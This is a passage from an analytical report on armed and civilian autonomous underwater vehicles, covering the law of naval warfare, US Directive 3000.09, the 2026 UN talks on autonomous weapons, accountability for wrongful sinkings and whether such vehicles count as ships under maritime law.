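The status of merchant ships depends most on context. They can become lawful targets if, for example, they carry enemy troops or actively resist a search. When navies are unsure about a merchant ship, they can send people aboard to check, which an uncrewed vehicle cannot do. Its commander can forbid it to attack any merchant ship, which seems the only safe order for a vehicle out of contact.

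### Proportionality and precautions

Sinking even a correctly identified enemy warship can be wrong. In law, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sparrow and Lucas argue that in ethics the lives of enemy sailors and soldiers count too. Their example is an attack on a base full of troops who pose no immediate threat, when the enemy has signed a surrender that takes effect the next day.

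Sparrow thought machines would be unable to make such judgments for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thought they might come to make them better than people do. Software has become far better at weighing context since 2016, which favours Lucas's view. But a submerged vehicle that is out of contact gets no news of the war, however well it reasons. If the enemy surrenders in the second week of a three-week mission, the vehicle will keep hunting for targets.

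Some of the calculation is simpler at sea, where fewer civilians are nearby and fewer units take part in a battle. Environmental damage is harder to judge, because currents spread the debris and people disagree about what a reef or a spawning ground is worth. Staff on land can settle part of this in advance, for instance by closing certain waters to attacks. They can also decide how much harm sinking a particular cruiser would justify, but that decision holds only while the cruiser matters as much as it did when they made it.

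The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, calls for forces to take all feasible measures to check what they are about to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the manual is not binding. Feasibility depends partly on the danger to a force's own people. A submarine captain can reasonably refuse to surface for a better look, but an uncrewed vehicle has no crew to protect. Sparrow and Lucas reason that it might therefore have to launch sensor buoys, give away its position by using active sonar, or even surface and wait for a person's permission. A requirement to wait for permission would rule out fully autonomous attacks.

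A navy can reply that other crews may depend on the vehicle, so losing it would also cost lives. This is a good reply if the vehicle is guarding a convoy, but a poor one if it is lying in wait off a harbour and could let a doubtful ship pass.

### Warship or weapon?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that carries the state's marks, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. Only warships may exercise belligerent rights, which include attacking, searching and capturing other ships. The US Navy's legal handbook also limits these rights to warships, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*.

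Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed ship can qualify as a warship. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, writing in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, says it can. The definition goes back to the 1856 abolition of privateering, in which governments licensed private ships, often with criminals among the crew, to attack enemy trade. On this reading, the drafters cared about discipline rather than having people on board. The Newport Manual, a guide to naval law first published in 2023, accordingly lets states designate uncrewed vessels as warships. The experts updating the San Remo Manual were divided, and many opposed the idea.

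*From technology to law* starts from the same history and concludes that a warship must have a disciplined crew physically on board. It adds that software cannot hold an officer's commission, so nobody commands a vessel that makes its own decisions with a human out of the loop. Michael Schmitt and David Goddard, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), also consider warship status unlikely.

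Heintschel von Heinegg's argument is convincing for a boat that a naval crew steers from land, because the crew is under discipline wherever it is. It is less convincing for a vehicle out of contact. A submarine captain can interpret written orders and disobey an unlawful one, but a vehicle's commanding officer on land can do neither until the vehicle returns.

The answer affects both what the vehicle may do and what it must be able to do.

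| Issue | If it is a warship | If it is a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking | It has belligerent rights of its own | It depends on the rights of the forces that use it |
| Foreign territorial waters | It may pass through peacefully, probably on the surface | It may not enter without consent |
| A target that surrenders after launch | It must recognise the surrender and hold fire | Sinking the target is a tragedy but not a crime, if the officer who launched it did not know |
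| The end of its run | It can go home | It must become harmless, if the torpedo rule applies |
| Survivors in the water | It must give whatever help it can | It probably has no duty, like a torpedo |

A navy might be tempted to claim a warship's right of passage for an armed underwater vehicle, but also to excuse it for missing a surrender because it is a torpedo. Nasu and Letts suggest a test that would make it harder to claim both. Under their test, a vehicle designed for a single use is probably a torpedo, while one that its owner can recover and reuse is not. A reusable vehicle that fires torpedoes would then be the ship, and only its torpedoes would be weapons. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that a navy could excuse even a single-use vehicle for missing a surrender if days passed between launch and attack.

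### Survivors in the water

Many people who survive the sinking of a ship later drown or die of exposure. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention therefore requires the warring parties, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, warn that uncrewed vessels could make this duty worthless without anyone breaking it, because no measures are possible if the only vessel nearby has no means of helping.

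Navies have never had to fit mines, torpedoes or cruise missiles with rescue equipment, which suggests that they need not fit it to robots either. Submarine crews have also had trouble fulfilling the duty to rescue survivors. In 1942 Allied forces attacked a German U-boat while it was rescuing survivors of the liner Laconia, which the Germans had sunk. Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered U-boats to stop rescuing people. German lawyers argued at Nuremberg that submarines have little room for survivors and are especially vulnerable on the surface.

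Sparrow and colleagues reply that a torpedo destroys itself when it hits, but a vehicle that fires torpedoes is still there afterwards. The vehicle has no crew to endanger, so the usual excuse for leaving survivors is weaker. They also point out that the engineers who decide what to put on board are unlikely ever to need rescuing, unlike the sailors who kept up the custom of rescue.

They say a vehicle could report where the survivors are, release life rafts, or take people on board, though they consider the last beyond current technology. They conclude that designers must give vessels above a certain size at least some ability to help. Reporting survivors' location and releasing rafts seem reasonable for an underwater vehicle. It could release a raft without surfacing, along with a radio buoy that starts transmitting only after the vehicle has moved away. People don't last long in cold water,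 so the delay would have to be short, and a navy would have to accept some risk of losing the vehicle.

### Two missions of three weeks

Tärnholm and Liwång (2022), in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, compare an armed and an unarmed vehicle on nearly the same mission. The fictional countries of Southland and Northland are at war, and their neighbour Eastland is neutral. The sea between them has islands, narrow straits, shipping lanes, fishing boats and a demilitarised zone. In both cases, a small, cheap AUV leaves Southland and spends three weeks without human contact. The unarmed vehicle watches ships enter and leave a Northland harbour and brings the information home. The armed one waits at the edge of Northland's territorial waters, attacks designated ships and reports whether it succeeded.

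The analysis of each case has three layers. The technical layer is the vehicle, including how well it navigates, avoids collisions and recognises ships. The sociotechnical layer is the people who use it and their tactics. The governance layer is the law and ethics that limit them.

Arming the vehicle changes the technical layer least. Armed or not, the vehicle has to stay out of Eastland's waters, the demilitarised zone and fishing nets. But going to the wrong harbour only spoils an unarmed vehicle's mission, whereas an armed vehicle may sink the wrong ship there. An armed vehicle must also recognise its targets and judge how much force is appropriate.

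In the sociotechnical layer, the purpose of control depends on whether the vehicle is armed. The unarmed vehicle can do little harm, so its operators mainly need to know that it will finish the job. Operators of the armed vehicle have to ask who may decide to use force, and its presence alone puts other ships at risk. Tärnholm and Liwång compare the armed AUV with a torpedo, whose users weigh the consequences before an attack they cannot reverse. The AUV chooses its target after launch, from information it has gathered itself. They expect the long delay between launch and attack to make the AUV more controversial than weapons that act sooner, and the delay may also make the mission hard to abort.

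Tärnholm and Liwång also criticise how people judge these machines. Discussion in the governance layer concentrates on extreme but unlikely disasters, while engineers weigh the gains and risks they expect. Tärnholm and Liwång think this imbalance produces resistance to change, and recommend using unarmed vehicles first to learn how reliable the vehicles are.

The recommendation is sensible, but a clean record of watching harbours would be weak evidence that a vehicle can choose targets well. A navy could get better evidence by having the unarmed vehicle record which ships it would have attacked, then checking what those ships were. Concentrating on the worst case also seems fair when the people who would die are passengers on a neutral ferry, who gain nothing from the mission.

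### Arguments for and against autonomous attack

Submarine work is dangerous, and Sparrow and Lucas say that taking crews out of submersibles is arguably a moral duty. This is a strong argument for uncrewed vehicles but a weaker one for letting them choose targets, because a vehicle that only finds and reports an enemy also keeps a crew out of danger. The argument supports autonomous attack only where no one else could strike in time, or where reporting would reveal the vehicle to the enemy.

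The argument that the water is uncluttered is stronger in the deep ocean than near a harbour. Suppose 1,000 ships pass a harbour during a mission, 5 of them enemy warships, and the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of the enemy warships and 99 per cent of the other ships. It would attack about 5 enemy warships and 10 other ships. In the deep ocean it might detect 20 submarines, none of them civilian, and so attack no civilian vessels, although some of the 20 could be neutral or friendly.

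Defenders of autonomy can answer that human crews also misidentify targets, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. Some ethicists would accept a machine that spares civilians as reliably as people do. Others think the law's demands apply to the human who decides to kill, so no error rate would be low enough. Even on the first view, 10 wrong ships out of 15 is far too many.

The lack of a communications link is an advantage in battle, because an enemy can jam a link or destroy the equipment it depends on, and a vehicle that transmits reveals its position. But without a link, nobody can call off an attack after a ceasefire. Torpedoes cannot always be called back either, but they run for only minutes, while a war can change a great deal during a vehicle's three-week mission.

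A partial solution is to send messages only one way. The vehicle could come near the surface at set times and listen for a coded broadcast that renews its permission to attack. Listening does not reveal its position as transmitting would, though approaching the surface carries some risk. If it receives no broadcast, it does not attack. An enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming the broadcast, but a navy that worries about sinking ships after a ceasefire should accept that.

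Escalation is harder to prevent by design. Sparrow and Lucas expect governments to send uncrewed vessels into places where they would not risk a crew. A coastal state might seize such a vessel or, as Nasu and Letts warn, destroy it and claim self-defence. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider that was only gathering data in the South China Sea, as the USNS Bowditch was recovering it.

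When a state captures an uncrewed vehicle, the owner may have less reason to retaliate because nobody has died. That reasoning doesn't apply when the vehicle sinks somebody's ship by mistake. Even a very reliable vehicle could frighten merchant ships out of a whole region. Sparrow and Lucas note that the law restricts drifting mines even though a given mine is very unlikely to hit a given ship.

Autonomous attack is therefore easiest to defend when a weapon much like CAPTOR hunts submarines in deep water, within a limited area and for a short time. Tärnholm and Liwång's armed vehicle operates in nearly the opposite conditions, alone for three weeks among ferries and fishing boats. Albrecht and colleagues' objection to machines that decide to kill would apply to both.

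### Large naval vehicles in 2026

Public accounts of large naval underwater vehicles describe their missions in more detail than how they make decisions. *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) identifies the Orca, made by Boeing and HII, as the US Navy's largest autonomous underwater vehicle. It lists the Orca's jobs as long-range reconnaissance, laying mines, seabed warfare, delivering payloads and gathering intelligence, but does not include choosing ships to attack. If an Orca lays a mine, people can choose the place beforehand, and the mine, rather than the Orca, then strikes the ship. Captain James Clark, who commands a naval special warfare task force, said at SOF Week that a human would tell the machine what to do and how, and that operators still needed to learn to trust it. Nasu and Letts cite a report that China has deployed two HSU-001 autonomous submarines for underwater surveillance.

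The word "autonomous" in such accounts is best read with some caution. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University, interviewed 20 people from Britain's defence ministry and industry for *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* and found that most confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The team also expects that some autonomous systems will never be certifiable as safe to operate themselves.

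Uncrewed vessels have already sunk warships, but they were surface boats. *From technology to law* lists three Russian ships that Ukraine reportedly sank with its MAGURA sea drones in 2024. Both sides use explosive boats, which the Newport Manual describes as remotely controlled and classes as weapons. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the US Navy first deployed an uncrewed surface vessel alongside an aircraft carrier and its escorts in October 2026, and discusses what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

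Defence analysts are already imagining underwater vehicles that attack by themselves. In one fictional scenario in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026), marines on a remote island send strike AUVs into a strategic waterway to engage enemy ships autonomously. In another, a large AUV detects a submarine and releases a smaller AUV, which surfaces and radios a report to a patrol aircraft. The aircraft then prepares to attack with torpedoes. The second scenario uses the AUVs' endurance and stealth but leaves the decision to fire with the aircraft's crew.

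## Military policy and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so it is mainly up to each government whether its navy may build an underwater vehicle that picks its own targets. The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on such weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty. The Pentagon issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

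### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon is also *operator-supervised* if an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

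A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. The Pentagon therefore treats choosing a class of targets as very different from choosing a particular target. Scharre and Horowitz also treated the difference as large, but Schraagen did not.

Tärnholm and Liwång's armed AUV, which waits near an enemy harbour for three weeks, could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its orders. If its commander designates one frigate whose engine noise the navy has recorded, the vehicle is semi-autonomous, even though nobody can contact it. If its orders are to sink any enemy warship, it is autonomous. It is not operator-supervised in either case, since that requires a working communications link.

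The distinction can also become unclear after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. An AUV's commander has the same problem over weeks instead of minutes. Four frigates that are in the same harbour on launch day may be in four different places by day ten. The commander's selection still holds if the vehicle recognises each ship by its sound, but if it looks for "the frigates off that harbour", the vehicle is choosing among whatever frigates it finds there.

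Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can tell what level is enough or who decides.

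For an AUV out of contact, a commander has to make all the judgments before launch, which the phrase does not rule out. In 2023 the Pentagon also deleted several references to "control". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The difference matters a great deal under water because the commander cannot control the mission after launch.

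### When nobody can intervene

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A vehicle out of contact cannot get that input, so it must end the attack. But the directive sets no maximum for the time or the area, so a commander who intends the vehicle to search a whole strait for three weeks can satisfy both limits.

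The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select targets that no operator had chosen if the communications link failed. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications, but its definitions still cover much of this. A weapon designed to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs the same review as any other autonomous weapon.

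The directive also lists "communications degradation" as a cause of failure, along with jamming and decoys, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Treating lost communications as a cause of failure makes sense for an aerial drone that normally has a link, but AUV missions are planned to run without one.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Nobody on land can do that to a submerged AUV that is out of contact. A navy could argue that an expiry timer and automatic onboard checks are enough. The timer would limit how long a faulty vehicle stays dangerous, but no automatic check will trip if the software classifies a ferry as a frigate with high confidence.

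### Senior review, and the ways around it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. Before development, the officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to ships and people who are not targets, and that tests are planned under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

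Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An AUV with orders to sink any enemy warship qualifies for none of these exemptions. It would also need new approvals if a substantial change to its software, targets or operating environment took it outside the original approval. For example, a vehicle approved for hunting submarines in the deep ocean would need new approvals before operating in a strait with heavy ferry traffic.

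The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also does not apply to mines. If the Navy classes CAPTOR, its moored torpedo launcher, as a mine, the directive does not cover it, even though it is autonomous. How a new underwater weapon is classified could therefore determine whether it gets a senior review.

Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, and that in 2023 an official declined to comment on individual systems. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon had no such weapons or had classified them in ways that avoided the review. The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon outright. Just Security reads current policy as not authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying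 them.

### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not announce it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes the doctrine's new chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

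The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise the deployment of such weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Human monitoring would put a person on the loop, but nobody can monitor an AUV that is out of contact. Only the doctrine's passage on complete autonomy applies to such a vehicle. That passage gives speed as the reason for autonomy, which is a weak reason for a vehicle that waits off a harbour for three weeks.

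Two months later, President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. There appears to be no public report of a new version as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. Just Security had urged the Pentagon to use the revision to settle how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. For AUVs, a limit on the time between an operator's choice of target and the attack would be at least as useful.

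The Pentagon is reorganising how it acquires and uses autonomous machines. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

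A new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate existing powers. The command's stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, which will put pressure on a review process that requires two rounds of senior approval. Under the current directive, combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon without any required senior approval. The head of the new command would presumably have that duty as well as the task of building systems quickly.

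### What the expert group agreed in September

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons its members consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its expert group finished three years of work on lethal autonomous weapon systems on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026 and adopted a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible agreement.

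In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarises them. They characterise the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies, and require human judgment and control. They also cover responsibility for a weapon's use, as well as testing and other ways to reduce risk throughout its life.

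The characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its designers' intentions. In a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, the chair explains that a weapon falls within it if people specify a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, but not if people have themselves identified a particular formation as the target. This is close to the American distinction and would give the same answers for the AUV, which would fall within the characterisation if ordered to sink any enemy warship but not if ordered to sink a particular frigate.

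Under an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. States should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" would matter a great deal under water, because a timer could take the place of a recall signal.

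The final text of the talks is weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text omits mention of design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

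The loss of predictability and reliability is especially serious for weapons that operate out of contact. Someone watching a drone can make up for some unpredictability by stopping it, but the commander of an armed AUV must rely on the prediction made before launch.

Governments will also disagree about what "control" means. Turkey said on record that the text should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a navy could count orders and limits set before launch as control, much as Ekelhof does for the pilot of an F-16.

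### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that go further. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which responded to the draft in August, proposes two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people set off by their presence or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow all other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

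The ICRC illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. At sea, a ferry might carry troops on the third day of an AUV's mission and holidaymakers on the tenth, while the AUV's orders still list the ferry as a target. A frigate is much less likely to change status in three weeks.

The table applies each set of rules to an AUV with orders to sink enemy warships, which nobody can recall for three weeks.

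| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of the AUV |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | American policy | Permitted after two senior approvals or a waiver |
| Expert group's draft of December 2025 | Superseded | Permitted with limits on area, time and number of attacks, and a means of deactivating itself |
| Elements of September 2026 | Agreed, not binding | Permitted if it can comply with the law of war and people can understand its likely effects |
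| ICRC's additions | Proposed | Permitted against warships, but not against merchant ships carrying troops |

None of them forbids a weapon just because nobody can recall it. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons with unpredictable effects. That ban could rule out a vehicle working among ferries and fishing boats, but perhaps not one hunting submarines in deep water. The ICRC wants to ban weapons that target people partly because they might kill fighters who are surrendering. A warship's crew can surrender too, but the proposed rule would still let the AUV sink their ship because the AUV's target profile represents a ship rather than people.

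### The November conference

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and they met for the seventh in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

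Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other country backed. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate had argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

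The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed spending five years drafting them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that countries can agree a treaty in 15 months, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Sources disagree about the position of France and Germany. РБК-Украина lists them among the opponents of a binding law, while IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one.

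Russia's argument about existing law is partly right. An AUV that sinks a ferry without any attempt to distinguish it from a warship is already an unlawful weapon. But the existing principles do not specify how many days a vehicle may hunt for targets, how large an area it may search, or how it must make itself harmless afterwards. The Hague Convention of 1907 set rules of this kind for mines and torpedoes, and its one-hour limit for drifting mines shows that governments can agree on numerical limits.

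The conference agreed on a compromise in the early hours of the last day. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

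Any of the opponents can block the result again in 2028. The supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for cluster munitions in 2008. That would be quicker, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the countries whose navies are most interested in armed AUVs might well stay out.

### Paying for a wrongful sinking

Rules about weapons do not fully settle who is accountable when a weapon sinks the wrong ship. Under the expert group's 2025 draft, responsibility stays with states and people, and states must ensure individual accountability. But a war crimes prosecutor normally has to prove a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*. That may be hard if an AUV mistakes a ferry for a frigate, because the vehicle has no intentions and its commander meant to sink a frigate.

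The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016 to deal with this. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation rather than punishment. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as making the state responsible in place of an individual. The families of the ferry's passengers could then claim compensation from the state without having to find a guilty officer.

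This suits an AUV, since the state that launched it is usually easier to identify than the person whose mistake caused the sinking. It would also give navies a financial reason to test their classifiers. But a rich state at war might treat the payments as an ordinary expense, and compensation does nothing for relatives who want a culprit punished. Families would also need a court or claims commission with authority over the state, which is hard to arrange during a war.

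### Telling the legislature

Malik and colleagues identify a second problem besides the missing *mens rea*. Time passes between the authorisation and the attack, so a commander can deny knowing what the weapon would do. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, but the problem is even clearer with an AUV that attacks three weeks after launch.

They are inconsistent about which of these gaps existing law closes. Their detailed argument suggests that the law closes the gap in time, at least for the state. International law makes a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its navy, however long ago the order was given. The commander's criminal guilt is harder to establish. In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a superior must have information about offences, and that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough. The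 International Criminal Court's statute sets a broader test for military commanders, who can be liable for what they "should have known". An AUV that sends no messages gives its commander no new information to act on.

A commander can therefore be morally to blame for taking a risk without being criminally guilty. The gap between blame and guilt should be narrower if the navy has measured the risk. An officer who launches a vehicle after reading that two of every three ships it attacks will be the wrong ones can hardly claim that they had no warning, though a court might still want more evidence than a statistic.

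Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous deployment. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted finding. Malik and colleagues expect this to deter empty paperwork, because consistent false testimony is harder to produce than a false memo, but acknowledge that nobody has tested the idea.

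They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that only the two US congressional intelligence committees, if any, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee generally cannot examine ongoing operations, and Australia's cannot review particular operations at all. The American committees would receive notice only of covert action, but a navy would normally run an armed AUV as a military operation. The best model they found is Canada's, where a minister can postpone a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the review can go ahead once the operation ends.

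A 72-hour deadline would also come too late to affect an AUV that sails on the day its commander signs the order. The committee would learn of a three-week mission on day three, with 18 days left and no way to stop the vehicle. Legislators could influence that mission only if they received notice before launch, or if the vehicle had to keep receiving coded renewals of its permission to attack.

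## Civil rules at sea and liability for harm

The owner of a civilian AUV has to find out which laws apply to it, and that can be hard. Most maritime law was written when every vessel had people on board, and much of it consists of duties for those people.

### Rules written for a crew

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) makes each country, as the "flag state", responsible for the ships that fly its flag. Article 94, in the United Nations' *Section 1. General Provisions*, requires the flag state to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications.

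Lawyers can read this broadly enough to cover a ship with nobody on board. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, point out that UNCLOS does not define "master". American law defines the master as the individual who has command of a vessel, so someone on land could qualify. Dutch law, however, seems to place the captain on board. The main safety treaty for shipping, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned" but sets no minimum number of people. Veal and colleagues think a government could accept a crew of zero if satisfied the ship was safe.

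These arguments work best for a remotely controlled ship, which somebody is steering at every moment. A court could perhaps treat the person who signed a survey AUV's mission order as its master. But unlike the master of an ordinary ship, that person gives all the orders in advance, without supervising the mission.

The collision regulations of 1972 have the same problem. Rule 2 puts good seamanship above the letter of the rules, and sometimes requires a vessel to depart from them to avoid immediate danger. Veal and colleagues argued in about 2018 that an autonomous vessel could comply with Rule 2 only under constant human supervision, because no control software of the time could judge when to depart from a rule. Software has since become much better at such judgments. Rule 5, which requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing, may be a more lasting obstacle, because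 Veal and colleagues read "sight" and "hearing" as human perception, which better software cannot supply.

These rules may not apply to most AUVs anyway. The regulations define a vessel as something that people use, or could use, for transport on water, and an AUV carries neither passengers nor cargo. The rules on conduct also cover only surface navigation. There are no equivalent rules under water, so nothing determines which of two AUVs on a collision course should give way. Veal and colleagues think AUV owners still owe other people a duty of care, but found no statute or court decision that sets the standard.

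### Ship, equipment or neither

UNCLOS gives ships rights as well as duties, but does not define "ship". In UNSW's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), the researcher Daiana Seabra Venancio says there is no consistent answer to whether AUVs are ships or equipment.

National definitions of a ship differ widely. Dutch law can treat almost any construction designed to float as a ship. German case law requires a hollow craft of more than insignificant size, which would exclude small AUVs. The US Supreme Court considers whether a reasonable observer would think a structure was designed, to a practical degree, to carry people or things on water. A survey AUV would probably fail that test. The British test is whether a vessel is "used in navigation", but British law doesn't define navigation. The law firm briefing *Beneath the Waves* (HFW, 2019) considers an AUV unlikely to be a ship under English law or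 most international conventions, and the Society for Underwater Technology agrees.

Veal and colleagues argue that UNCLOS deliberately leaves each flag state to decide what counts as a ship, and that other countries must accept its decision. Article 91 lets every state set the conditions for granting its nationality to ships, and those conditions could include a definition of "ship". They also argue that the treaty could cover robots even if its drafters did not have them in mind, because general words in a treaty can acquire new meanings. In 2009, for example, the International Court of Justice held that "commerce", in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, included tourism.

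That reply is persuasive for new kinds of ship, but it would also let a country register a small drifting sensor as a ship and claim a ship's rights for it. Governments have not accepted the principle either. When China seized an American glider in 2016, the United States called it a vessel with sovereign immunity and China called it an unidentified device. China returned the glider, but the two countries never settled whether it was a vessel.

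UNCLOS also uses the words "device" and "equipment" without defining them. An AUV that stays near a research ship and returns to it looks like the ship's equipment. GroJIL's *How Should International Law Deal with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles (AUVs)?* finds some support for this in a 1972 draft treaty on ocean data systems that never entered into force. But a crew could later launch the same AUV from a quay, with no mother ship. Veal and colleagues suggest that a vehicle can be research equipment and also a ship in its own right when it navigates independently.

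The table shows what depends on the answer.

| Issue | If the AUV is a ship | If it is equipment or a device |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A state must take responsibility for its safety and put a qualified master in charge | Those duties do not apply, though the state still governs the owner |
| Interference on the high seas | Normally only the flag state may stop it | Unclear |
| Another country's territorial sea | It may pass through on the surface, showing its flag | It probably needs permission |
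| Research in another country's waters | It needs consent, perhaps separately from the mother ship | It needs consent, which the mother ship's permit may cover |
| Salvage | A rescuer can claim a reward | A rescuer can claim a reward |

Whether an underwater vehicle counts as a ship matters most for its right of passage. Ships have a right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, as long as they do not threaten that country's peace or security. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* notes that they can also use straits such as Hormuz and Malacca. Under the decision tree in Liliansa (2025), in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, a vehicle that is not a ship has no passage rights. UNCLOS mentions "other underwater vehicles" once, in Article 20, which requires them to surface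 and show their flag during innocent passage. The article falls under a heading about rules for all ships, which suggests that at least some AUVs are ships.

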